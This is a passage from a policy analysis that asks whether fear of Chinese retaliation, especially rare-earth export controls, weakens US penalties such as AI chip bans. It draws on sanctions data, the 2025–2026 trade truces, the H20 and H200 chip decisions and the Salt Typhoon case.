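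The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES) dataset is much larger and includes security disputes. It covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. Researchers searched news archives for possible cases, wrote a summary of each, and had coders record the details (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014, *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*). In 567 cases governments only threatened sanctions, and in 845 they imposed them. Counting negotiated settlements as successes and cases with no known outcome as failures, 262 of the threat-only cases (46%) succeeded, compared with 314 of the cases where sanctions were imposed (37%). Threats still did better, but by 9 percentage points instead of the 25 Drezner found.

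These results matter for retaliation because a threat to retaliate is a threat to impose sanctions unless the other state refrains from punishing. If such threats work best when nobody has to carry them out, retaliation will be most effective when it is only threatened. The success rates may not carry over, since Drezner's cases all involve pressure by the United States, and a state threatening the United States would usually have less leverage.

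### Do governments really calculate like this?

The model at the start of this section assumes that each side closely considers the other's costs. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021) tested that assumption in *Talking to the Hand*, using TIES. They started from a game in which one state threatens sanctions without knowing whether its opponent would give in or hold out once the sanctions began. The game predicts that threats succeed more often when the sanctions would cost the threatening state little, because the opponent then has more reason to believe the threat. It predicts the same when the issue matters more to the threatening state.

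They found no support for these predictions or for several others from the same game, and concluded that the two sides seem to take very little notice of each other. This is a problem for the chip model, in which a violator grows bolder as punishment becomes more expensive for the enforcing state. Poor measurement may be part of the explanation, since TIES mostly grades costs as minor, major or severe, based on coders' reading of case summaries. But Morgan and Kobayashi tried several measures and datasets and got similar results. They suggest that researchers should study sanctions more as law enforcement and look at how individual businesses adjust to them. If officials treat chip penalties as routine enforcement, they may punish some violations that a government weighing every cost would let pass.

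Some evidence suggests that governments do look ahead. Peksen and Peterson (2016), in *Sanctions and Alternate Markets*, studied American sanctions from 1950 to 2005 and found that Washington was less likely to impose them on countries that could shift their trade more easily because their allies had large economies. This suggests that Washington avoids penalties that won't hurt much, but it doesn't show that it avoids those that would provoke retaliation. This result and the earlier one can both be true if governments notice large, lasting facts about an opponent but are bad at judging its resolve in a particular dispute.

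### The penalties nobody recorded

TIES includes threats that governments made and didn't carry out, but not penalties that they considered in private and dropped. Drezner acknowledges this in a footnote, noting that states may decide against threatening sanctions they expect to fail, and that other states may avoid offending because they expect sanctions. The first point applies equally to expected retaliation, and a government that drops a penalty for that reason has little incentive to announce it.

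The missing cases can badly distort estimates of the risk of retaliation. Imagine 100 detected violations. In 60 of them, the violator would retaliate against a penalty 75% of the time, and in the other 40, only 25% of the time. If governments can tell the two groups apart and punish only the safer 40, the records will show retaliation in 10 of the 40 cases, or 25%. If they had punished all 100, they would have faced retaliation in 55. Using the recorded 25% as the value of $r$ would greatly underestimate the risk of punishing a dangerous violator.

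Statistical methods can correct for some of this. Mertens uses a Heckman model, which estimates which disputes lead to sanctions before estimating which sanctions lead to retaliation. But the correction depends on how accurate the first estimate is, and that estimate can't include reasons that governments didn't disclose.

A written penalty for chip tampering would also be hard to study. Morgan and colleagues leave out standing threats until a country breaks the rule in question. The United States in a sense threatens every country with sanctions if it sponsors terrorists or tests a nuclear weapon, and it would be absurd to count all of those threats as successes. But if a standing penalty did stop a state from tampering, it would produce no case, and neither would a violation that a government found and kept quiet about. Publicly known violations that went unpunished are therefore especially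 useful evidence, above all when officials explained at the time why they held back.

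## What did China's rare-earth controls achieve in 2025 and 2026?

China's restrictions on rare earths are the clearest recent case of a state retaliating against American economic pressure and gaining something from it. During the dispute, the United States introduced a rule meant to make a blacklist harder to evade, China responded ten days later, and the United States suspended the rule about six weeks after it took effect. The dispute did not, however, begin with a broken agreement.

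### From tariffs to a truce

By 2025, the United States and China routinely responded quickly to each other's trade measures. According to *Beijing's Critical Raw Material Weapon*, a study for the EU Institute for Security Studies (Teer, 2026), China announced controls on graphite three days after Washington widened its chip export controls on 17 October 2023. China also took three days to respond to a new 10% US tariff in February 2025, with controls on tungsten and four other materials.

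On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced much larger "reciprocal" tariffs. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets and other parts containing them. Most of the seven were heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep working at high temperatures. The requirement covered exports to every country. Teer says this was because American firms could otherwise have bought the materials through third countries, and because much of the Chinese material America uses arrives inside parts made in Japan or Europe.

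Within weeks, carmakers on three continents reported shortages. The United States and China agreed to a 90-day truce, and in June their negotiators settled on a framework in London. The United States expected its carmakers to regain access to magnets, and agreed to keep admitting Chinese students to its universities. In *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, doubted that the deal would last.

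It lasted until the autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department brought in the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least 50% of. Until then, a blacklisted company could often keep buying American technology through a subsidiary that wasn't on the list. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026) says the change would have added thousands of Chinese groups to the blacklist.

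China responded on 9 October with a package of export controls that Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, called its most stringent yet. The package covered five more rare earths, battery technology, and the know-how for mining, refining and magnet-making. China also claimed authority over goods made abroad. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a magnet if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value, or if it was made using Chinese technology. The United States has long had a similar rule for foreign goods made with American technology.

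Chinese officials did not make clear whether the rule covered only parts, such as magnets, or also finished products. Teer points out that if it covered finished products, Volkswagen would need Beijing's permission to ship a car from Europe to America. Evenett cites an assessment that the rule could even have applied to a processor made in America and bound for an American laboratory. China planned to refuse most licences for military users and to decide semiconductor applications case by case.

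Washington threatened a further tariff of 100%. On 30 October, Trump and Xi Jinping met near Busan in South Korea and agreed a truce. China suspended the October package for a year and promised to issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. The truce also addressed other tariffs, port fees and farm purchases.

The exchange favoured China on export controls. The Affiliates Rule was already in force, while China's claim to control foreign goods would not have taken effect until 1 December, and China kept its April licensing rules. But China also had reasons to settle, because without a deal an earlier truce would have lapsed in November and tariffs above 100% would have returned.

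### How the licences work

China's controls allow rare-earth exports under licence. The exporter applies to China's Ministry of Commerce and has to describe the foreign buyer, the product the buyer will make, and often the buyer's customers. The ministry can approve the application quickly, reject it, or leave it pending. For items that may affect national security, the ministry also needs permission from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which takes longer.

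China can tighten the controls without announcing anything, because officials only have to work more slowly or ask for more documents. The ministry aims to process applications within 45 days, but 40% of the companies in a survey by the EU Chamber of Commerce in China said it had taken longer. By early September 2025, almost three months after the London talks, the ministry had approved 19 of the 141 rare-earth applications in another Chamber survey. EU officials put the approval rate at about 50% in October and 75% by December. The April licensing requirement stayed in force throughout.

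General licences are less burdensome, but they limit how much a company can import. Teer reports that the ministry caps a company's yearly imports at its average over the previous three years and lets it import no more than a quarter of that in any three months. A company that imported 9,000 kg of magnets over three years could therefore buy 3,000 kg in the next year, at most 750 kg per quarter. (In Teer's version of this example, the company imports 9,000 kg in each of the three years, which doesn't fit the cap.) These limits make it hard for companies to stockpile Chinese supplies, and they penalise growing companies.

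Some applicants have also had to supply photographs of sensitive components, including drone motors. The EU has a system for flagging its most urgent cases to China. This helps companies get their shipments, but it may show Chinese officials where a cutoff would hurt most.

Beijing presents these controls as ordinary regulation. Experts quoted in China Daily's *Rules-based critical mineral export oversight enhanced* (2026) describe a move towards "rules-based management" that protects strategic resources, and the Chinese government says it approves eligible requests. That position would be useful to Beijing in a dispute over chips. Suppose a state found doctored chips and banned further sales to China, and China then left applications from that state's carmakers unanswered for three months. The shortage would be obvious, but the state would struggle to prove that it was retaliation, and allies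 that had promised to help against coercion could argue about whether any had occurred.

### What happened to factories, prices and exports?

Some manufacturers held only about a week's supply of magnets when the April controls began. Suzuki suspended production of one model in Japan, and carmakers in India cut output. Companies surveyed by the EU Chamber reported seven production stoppages in August 2025 and expected 46 more in September. One firm thought the controls would cost it 20% of its global revenue that year.

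Teer believes the published cases understate the damage because companies keep quiet about losses to protect their share prices and their next licence. That is plausible, but companies also have a reason to stress the harm when they want their governments to act. The 46 stoppages were also a forecast. The known losses were far below the hundreds of billions of dollars that a long cutoff might cost, and Washington made concessions well before losses reached that level.

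Prices rose sharply outside China but held steady inside it. Dysprosium and terbium cost four times as much in Europe as in China over 2025. Gallium, a metal used in chips and radar, reached a record $1,850 per kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its price at the start of 2025, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*. The price gap offsets some of China's losses from the controls, because Chinese manufacturers get cheaper materials than their foreign competitors. Some of those competitors may also move production to China, where they can export a finished engine without a licence.

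Trade figures after Busan are more surprising. Evenett compared Chinese customs data for November 2025 to April 2026 with the same months in the four previous years.

| Destination | Magnets shipped, million kg | Change from four-year average |
|---|---|---|
| World | 33.2 | +25% |
| European Union | 14.1 | +36% |
| Southeast Asia (ASEAN) | 4.59 | +22% |
| South Korea | 3.69 | +29% |
| United States | 3.06 | −9% |
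| Japan | 1.40 | +50% |
| United Kingdom | 0.31 | −4% |

China sold more magnets worldwide than in any of the four earlier periods, but fewer to the United States. Evenett suggests that the drop in US sales may be China's delayed punishment of the United States for starting the trade war, while acknowledging that customs data can't separate refused licences from weak demand.

Evenett also found that China sent the United States no dysprosium or neodymium metal in those six months. This means little, because there had been earlier periods with none. The United States mostly buys these elements inside finished products, and the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* notes that the country imported only traces of dysprosium even before the controls.

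Yttrium, which jet engine makers use in coatings that keep parts from melting, is in short supply. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that China sent the United States 333 tons in the eight months before the restrictions and 17 tons between April and December 2025, a fall of 95%. Shipments rose to 20 tons in February 2026, still less than a third of the January 2025 level. Aerospace manufacturers said they were rationing yttrium and might have to halt some production.

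American magnet imports did not recover later in 2026. They were 20% below the 2022–2024 average for the year to July, according to Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026). August imports were 512 tonnes, down 13% on a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Evenett warns against reading much into a single month. In November, Baskaran and Max Martin of CSIS found that American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75% below pre-restriction levels (reported in Newsroom America, 2026). The same month, a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), described shipments as "far below" earlier levels.

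How well the truce appears to have worked depends on which shortfall is used. The 9% and 20% figures are for magnets, while the 75% figure is for rare-earth imports and probably reflects severe shortages of particular materials such as yttrium. Global totals also depend on what is counted. The Russian news agency PRIME (2026) reported that China's exports of rare-earth metals fell by 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of 2026. Overall, the figures suggest that China eased the pressure on most buyers but kept the United States short of a few materials it badly needs.

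### What did the truce leave in place?

After Busan, Trump said that "all of the rare earth has been settled", and the White House announced that China would in effect remove every control it had imposed since 2023. China never publicly agreed to that, as Teer notes in a later report for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Dismantling China's Supply-Chain Weapon* (2026). China had suspended only the October package and its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

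| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licensing of gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US (December 2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on sales to US military users (December 2024) | In force |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths and their magnets (April 2025) | In force |
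| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese controls of 9 October 2025, including the 0.1% rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The suspension never covered the measure that stopped factories in 2025, and Washington had to raise the shortages again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House then announced that China would address American concerns about yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium, according to the briefing *From Industrial Policy to Coercion*.

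The one-year suspensions ran out in November 2026, and both governments renewed them for about two months. On 9 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed the Affiliates Rule until 10 January. China extended its pause on the October controls to the same date that day, according to the Reuters report *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (AsiaOne, 2026). On 24 November, China also extended its suspension of the mineral ban and kept stricter checks on graphite on hold, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

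China extended the suspension of its ban on critical mineral exports, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stressed that this did not eliminate its export controls (quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). The day after the announcement, Washington said it planned a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Reuters expects any longer extension of the truce to wait until Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

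Short renewals let both sides keep threatening each other, and a penalty for chip tampering would now come during this bargaining. Beijing could respond by letting the suspensions lapse, without passing a new law. But it doesn't do this after every US move. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November, and five days later China still extended its suspension of the mineral ban.

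### Lasting leverage or a spent weapon?

Herndon (2025) argued in *The Rare Earth Pause*, shortly after the Busan truce, that it gave other countries the time they needed to weaken China's leverage. Herndon predicted that China would still have that leverage by November 2026, but "it just won't hit anywhere near as hard". CSIS concluded that the controls had backfired. It counted over $7.3 billion in American government commitments to new supply, along with agreements with Australia, Japan, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 the Australian firm Lynas became the first company outside China to produce dysprosium oxide in commercial quantities.

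November 2026 has passed, and Herndon's forecast looks too optimistic. In 2025 American mines and plants supplied only a third of the rare-earth compounds and metals the United States used, and China supplied nearly half. Many of the projects CSIS lists depend on letters of intent, and CSIS says China still has significant leverage. From 1 January 2027 the Pentagon will bar its contractors from using Chinese rare earths and magnets, but CSIS doubted in the spring that they could all comply by then.

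The other reading is that China found a way to make Washington more hesitant to impose economic penalties in general. CSIS says that rare-earth controls have "repeatedly restrained" American use of tariffs, sanctions, blacklists and export controls. The truce also lets Beijing deliver on its promises gradually. "They'll do it step by step," Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters. China can use whatever it holds back as leverage if Washington takes a harder line.

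For the next few years, the evidence favours this second reading. China never cut off supplies for long enough to learn how much damage it could do, and it still has the licensing system that caused the shortages. But "lasting" may be too strong, since new mines and refineries could make the threat much weaker in the 2030s. A government that expects to enforce a chip agreement in ten years has less to fear from limits on magnet exports than one that finds doctored chips in 2027.

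China's gains so far are also temporary. Washington has only suspended the Affiliates Rule, which returns on 10 January unless the Commerce Department acts again. While the rule is suspended, blacklisting a Chinese company for tampering with chips would be a weaker penalty than in October 2025, because the company's unlisted subsidiaries could still buy American goods that don't otherwise need a licence.

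## Did the United States soften AI chip controls in return?

The Affiliates Rule dealt with which Chinese companies could buy American technology. Between the summer of 2025 and January 2026, Washington also loosened its limits on which AI chips and chip-design tools they could buy. A ban on chip sales is the most obvious penalty for tampering with chips, so it matters whether China's rare-earth controls caused the loosening. They probably did in the summer of 2025, but the evidence points mostly to other causes for the larger change that winter.

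| Product | Restricted | Eased | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Spring 2025 | Summer 2025 | American suppliers can sell in China again |
| Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | July 2025 | Sales under licences that the government promised to grant |
| H20 and AMD's MI308 | April 2025 | August 2025 | 15% of the revenue to go to the US government |
| Nvidia's H200 and similar chips | Under controls dating from 2022 | Announced December 2025, in force January 2026 | Case-by-case licences, a cap on volume and a 25% tariff |

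### Chips for magnets

The H20 was the most powerful AI chip that earlier American rules let Nvidia sell in China. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to ship the chip there. Officials said that H20s might end up in a Chinese supercomputer and that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025). On 14 July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised it the licences.

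Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the reversal to rare earths. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, in a story carried by Malay Mail (2025). On CNBC the same day, he said of the Chinese, "we told them that we would start to resell them" (quoted in NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025)).

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied to Congress that there was any quid pro quo and cited the H20 restriction as proof that the administration was getting tougher. He later called the same restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London", the sites of that spring's trade talks. When asked again in July about a quid pro quo, he said it was "all part of a mosaic".

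The curbs on design software, which engineers need to lay out a modern chip, seem to have been part of the same bargain. Fortune (2025) reported that after the London talks in June, Lutnick said the United States would remove measures it had imposed in response to the rare-earth problem, without specifying which ones. Later that month he told Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) that once China delivered the rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures". Synopsys and Cadence, American suppliers of the software, could sell in China again by the time Farrell and Newman's essay appeared in Foreign Affairs that summer.

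Farrell and Newman wrote that administration officials "now acknowledge" making concessions on chip controls in return for minerals that American carmakers badly needed. That is a fair reading of what Lutnick said, but it slightly overstates what Bessent said. They also cite a speech in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that adversaries, including China, could hold America's industrial dependence "over our head".

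Officials had a motive to say they removed the H20 control in exchange for magnets, because that sounds better than saying Nvidia asked them to. In the same interview, Bessent also gave a different reason, that Huawei and other Chinese makers already had an equivalent chip. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) asked the Commerce Department why, if the H20 had threatened national security in April, it was removing the control three months later. Huawei's chips can hardly explain the change, because they were probably about as good in April as in July. Between those months, however, car factories had run short of magnets.

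Both summer easings roughly restored the controls that had applied in March. China regained access to products it had been able to buy before, so its retaliation cancelled new American restrictions but left the old ones in place. A penalty for tampering would also be a new restriction, so retaliation could cancel it too.

### A price for the licences

AP News' *US will get a 15% cut of Nvidia and AMD chip sales* (2025) reported that Nvidia and AMD agreed in August to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal to secure their licences. Trump confirmed the agreement. Nvidia had estimated that the April restriction would cost it $15 billion in revenue. If Nvidia had recovered all those sales, the government's 15% would have been about $2.3 billion.

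Retaliation can't explain the 15% fee, since China gained nothing from it. The fee doesn't explain the July decision very well either, because it became public only a month later. Washington seems more likely to have added it once the licences were already open to negotiation. In December, Reuters still described the fee as a proposal.

### The H200 goes further

Allowing H200 sales was a much bigger concession. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25%. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. The government collects the 25% as an import tax when the chips pass through the United States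 for a security review on their way from Taiwan to China.

The formal rule followed on 15 January. Until then, officials had presumed that they would refuse any application to sell such chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they judge each application separately if the exporter meets certain conditions:

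- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- Sales to China may not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that American customers need.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, including those who use the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country.

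The official reasons for the change do not include minerals. Trump spoke of taxpayers, jobs and manufacturing, according to DW. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Trump made the announcement less than six weeks after the Busan truce, having told Xi about it beforehand, which gives some reason to suspect that it was part of the deal. Eric Hirschhorn, a senior Commerce official under Obama, called it "a terrible mistake to trade off national security for advantages in trade". But the timing doesn't prove that the concession was a condition of the truce, and Beijing's behaviour over the next year makes it hard to believe that China had insisted on it.

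### Approved in Washington, held up in Beijing

Within days, the White House AI adviser David Sacks complained, "They're rejecting our chips" (quoted in Bloomberg's *China Is 'Rejecting' H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025)). By May 2026 the United States had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any. Hunnicutt (2026) reported from that month's summit in Beijing that Trump said this was because the Chinese "want to try and develop their own". The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls at the summit.

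In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could now buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should favour Chinese processors for running them. The first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences, but each buyer had to keep most of its American-approved allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received roughly 10,000 each, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026).

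Meanwhile, the United States had been approving more AI chip sales to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. Three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

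Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November, the day after the United States issued tighter rules, Colette Kress, then standing in as chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

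Chinese companies wanted the chips. In late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. The obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. According to Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026), Beijing no longer seemed to treat looser American chip controls as a top priority.

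That is evidence, though not conclusive, that retaliation did not cause the H200 decision. China's priorities may have shifted between December and May, and a government can want a restriction lifted without wanting its companies to buy much. Beijing may also care more about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Before the May summit, The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* predicted that China would ask for looser limits on that equipment, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would ask the Chinese to let the H200s in and ease their curbs on magnets and gallium.

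### Huawei, Huang and the wish for a deal

The argument for keeping China dependent on American technology best fits the decision to sell the H200. Lutnick had said the previous summer that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Fortune (2025)). Officials thought that selling China nothing would help Huawei, and they saw the H200 as a compromise between selling nothing and selling Blackwell chips. This explains why they chose a chip good enough to compete with Huawei's but older than Nvidia's best.

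Trump also concluded that the risk was fairly low because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a single anonymous source cited in Bloomberg's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025). That reasoning overlooks production capacity. Huawei can match a stronger system by wiring together more of its own chips, but Epoch AI's production estimates suggest it can't make nearly enough of them to replace Nvidia. The plan to keep China dependent also required China to buy the chips, and it mostly didn't buy them.

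Nvidia's lobbying probably mattered in both cases. The company made $17 billion in sales in China in the year to January 2025, 13% of its total. Huang met Trump days before the H20 reversal, and lobbied for months before the H200 rule. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) describes Huang as perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China. But he had been arguing against the controls for years, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why Washington lifted the H20 restriction when it did. It may explain why Washington included the H20 in what it offered in exchange for magnets. Lobbying also had limits, since Trump still refused to allow Blackwell sales.

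Revenue explains the terms better than it explains the decisions themselves. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise about $600 million if customs valued them at their sale price. Trump could announce that revenue, but it is a small sum for the federal government.

The President's wish for a deal is the hardest explanation to separate from retaliation. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that Trump has a record of making deals over the objections of those who want a harder line on Beijing. That record fits the summer bargain well, and it could explain why he approved the H200 while trying to preserve the truce. But one reason to want a truce is that China can stop shipping magnets, so retaliation could have made Trump more willing to approve the H200 in December even if nobody in Beijing had asked for it. This would be very hard to prove or disprove.

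### If a ban can be bargained back

The earlier model treated the penalty's cost to the violator, $S$, as fixed. The H20 case suggests that retaliation can reduce it after the enforcing state has acted. Let $b$ be the chance that the violator gets a chip ban lifted early, and $f$ the share of the harm it has suffered by then. The expected cost of being punished becomes

$$S\,(1-b+bf).$$

In the example with invented numbers, punishment cost the violator 100, and the violator refrained from tampering if the chance of punishment after detection was above 0.375. Suppose instead that the penalty is a two-year ban whose harm builds up evenly, and that the violator expects a 60% chance of getting it lifted after three months, about as long as the H20 restriction lasted. Then $f$ is 0.125, the expected cost falls to 47.5, and the chance of punishment has to be above 0.79 to deter tampering. This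 calculation may still overstate the ban's deterrent effect, because a chip cutoff takes time to do harm.

The violator has to give something up to get the ban lifted. But if its concession is to resume mineral exports that it stopped after the ban began, it ends up in roughly the same position as before the ban, which is the outcome Iklé warned about.

A penalty for tampering might be harder to trade away than the H20 restriction was. The April restriction was based on concern about what China might do with the chips, and officials could later say they had become less concerned. But if inspectors had found broken seals, a government that resumed sales before the violator handed over the doctored chips would be admitting that its agreement could be broken with little penalty. Embarrassment may not stop it, though. The administration went ahead with the H20 reversal even after the Republican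 chairman of the House committee on China and its senior Democrat questioned or condemned it in July 2025.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 also weakens the case for relying on a chip ban. If a government leaves 600,000 foreign chips in Hong Kong while its own companies are short of computing power, losing those chips is a weaker threat than their market price suggests. It might worry more about losing chipmaking equipment or the software to design its own chips.

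The United States would need its allies' help to cut off a country's supply of chipmaking equipment, and they will remember its July reversal on the H20 chip. After that reversal, Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, said that China had tried for more than 40 years to make American export controls negotiable and had "finally succeeded". He expected allies to wonder why they should restrict their own sales to China when Washington was prepared to trade such restrictions away. If Washington asked the Dutch government to stop ASML's sales over a tampering case, the Dutch could reasonably ask how long Washington planned to keep its own ban in place.

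## Has fear of retaliation stopped penalties for detected violations?

The United States imposed the H20 restriction and then bargained it away. Fear of retaliation can also stop a penalty before it is imposed, even when a government has caught the violator. This seems to have happened in late 2025, when Washington reportedly dropped planned sanctions over Chinese hacking to protect the Busan truce. But in 2026 it tightened its chip rules twice, and it let the second rule take effect after China had threatened countermeasures.

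### The Salt Typhoon sanctions

In the espionage campaign known as Salt Typhoon, Chinese-linked hackers spent years targeting American and foreign telecom companies and the network of one US state's Army National Guard. They reportedly got into the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*. On 3 December 2025, the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, to avoid derailing the truce, which was then five weeks old. The newspaper also reported that the administration would not introduce major new export controls against China.

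The report relied on several US officials and other people familiar with the matter, all unnamed. Reuters could not immediately verify it and got no reply from the White House, according to Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025). A Treasury spokesperson declined to discuss the pause with Axios. Another official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security", a statement that does not deny the pause. The report is probably right, but no public document confirms that the sanctions were ready or explains why officials stopped them. It is clearer that no public penalty followed, since Axios found a week later that the administration had not publicly responded to Salt Typhoon or several other Chinese cyberattacks.

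Officials may have feared several kinds of retaliation. The official quoted by Axios said China had promised under the truce to crack down on fentanyl ingredients, buy American farm products and keep rare earths flowing. China could have broken any of these promises in response to sanctions, though losing soybean sales would hurt the United States much less than losing rare-earth magnets. Matt Pearl of CSIS noted that earlier administrations also commonly toned down their actions against China during economic negotiations. Some of the restraint might therefore have occurred even if China had no hold over rare earths. Pearl also pointed out that the U.S. government could still indict individual hackers, restrict visas or launch its own cyberattacks, possibly without announcing them.

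The United States was less reluctant to punish Iran. In August 2026 the Treasury sanctioned Iranian hackers over breaches of critical infrastructure, and four of the five people it named had been facing criminal charges since the previous week (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches*). One would expect this contrast if Chinese economic leverage explains the restraint toward China. But the United States was already on much worse terms with Iran than with China, and sanctioning a few hackers is a smaller step than sanctioning a ministry.

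Salt Typhoon is the closest parallel to chip tampering so far, because American officials had detected the violation, linked it to China and prepared a penalty for part of the Chinese state. The main difference is that spying on another country's telephone networks doesn't break an arms-control agreement, and the United States spies too. Washington would have more to gain from punishing a state that had signed a chip agreement and secretly broken it, since other members would see how it responded. But most broken seals would alarm a president less than foreign spying on his own phone.

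### The shelved technology curbs

Early in 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had put a whole group of technology restrictions on hold before a planned summit in Beijing. The story, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, listed these measures:

- a ban on China Telecom's operations in the United States
- limits on sales of Chinese equipment for American data centres
- a ban on domestic sales of routers made by TP-Link, a California company spun off from a Chinese one
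- a ban on the American internet business of China Unicom and China Mobile
- a ban on sales of Chinese electric trucks and buses

The sources were again anonymous. The Commerce Department didn't confirm the list and said it was actively using its powers to address risks from foreign technology.

These restrictions were mostly meant to prevent future spying and sabotage, so shelving them is different from leaving a proven violation unpunished. The timing also makes it less clear that fear of retaliation was the reason they were shelved. Two of the sources said that Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security had delayed the measures through much of 2025, before the truce, saying that he needed support from the White House and the Commerce Secretary. After the truce, department leaders told the staff responsible for foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia". The truce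 seems to have strengthened an existing reluctance, though China had been restricting rare earths since April, which could have contributed to the earlier delays too.

Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, made the clearest case that rare earths explained the restraint. She said China had made clear that stable relations depended on no more technology restrictions, and that it had the leverage and the will to use it. "It ties the president's hands," she said. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, warned that the restraint was giving Beijing new leverage in telecoms, data centres and electric vehicles. If Pottinger is right, holding back once makes retaliation more damaging the next time, so $R$ in the earlier model would grow while the enforcing state waited.

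### Six companies accused

In September 2026 the US government publicly accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies used proxy services to get around geographic restrictions and saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk and sharing them.

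The advisory recommended ways for American companies to protect themselves but imposed no penalty on the six. The US government took two other steps against Chinese AI companies in October, but neither was clearly a punishment for distillation.

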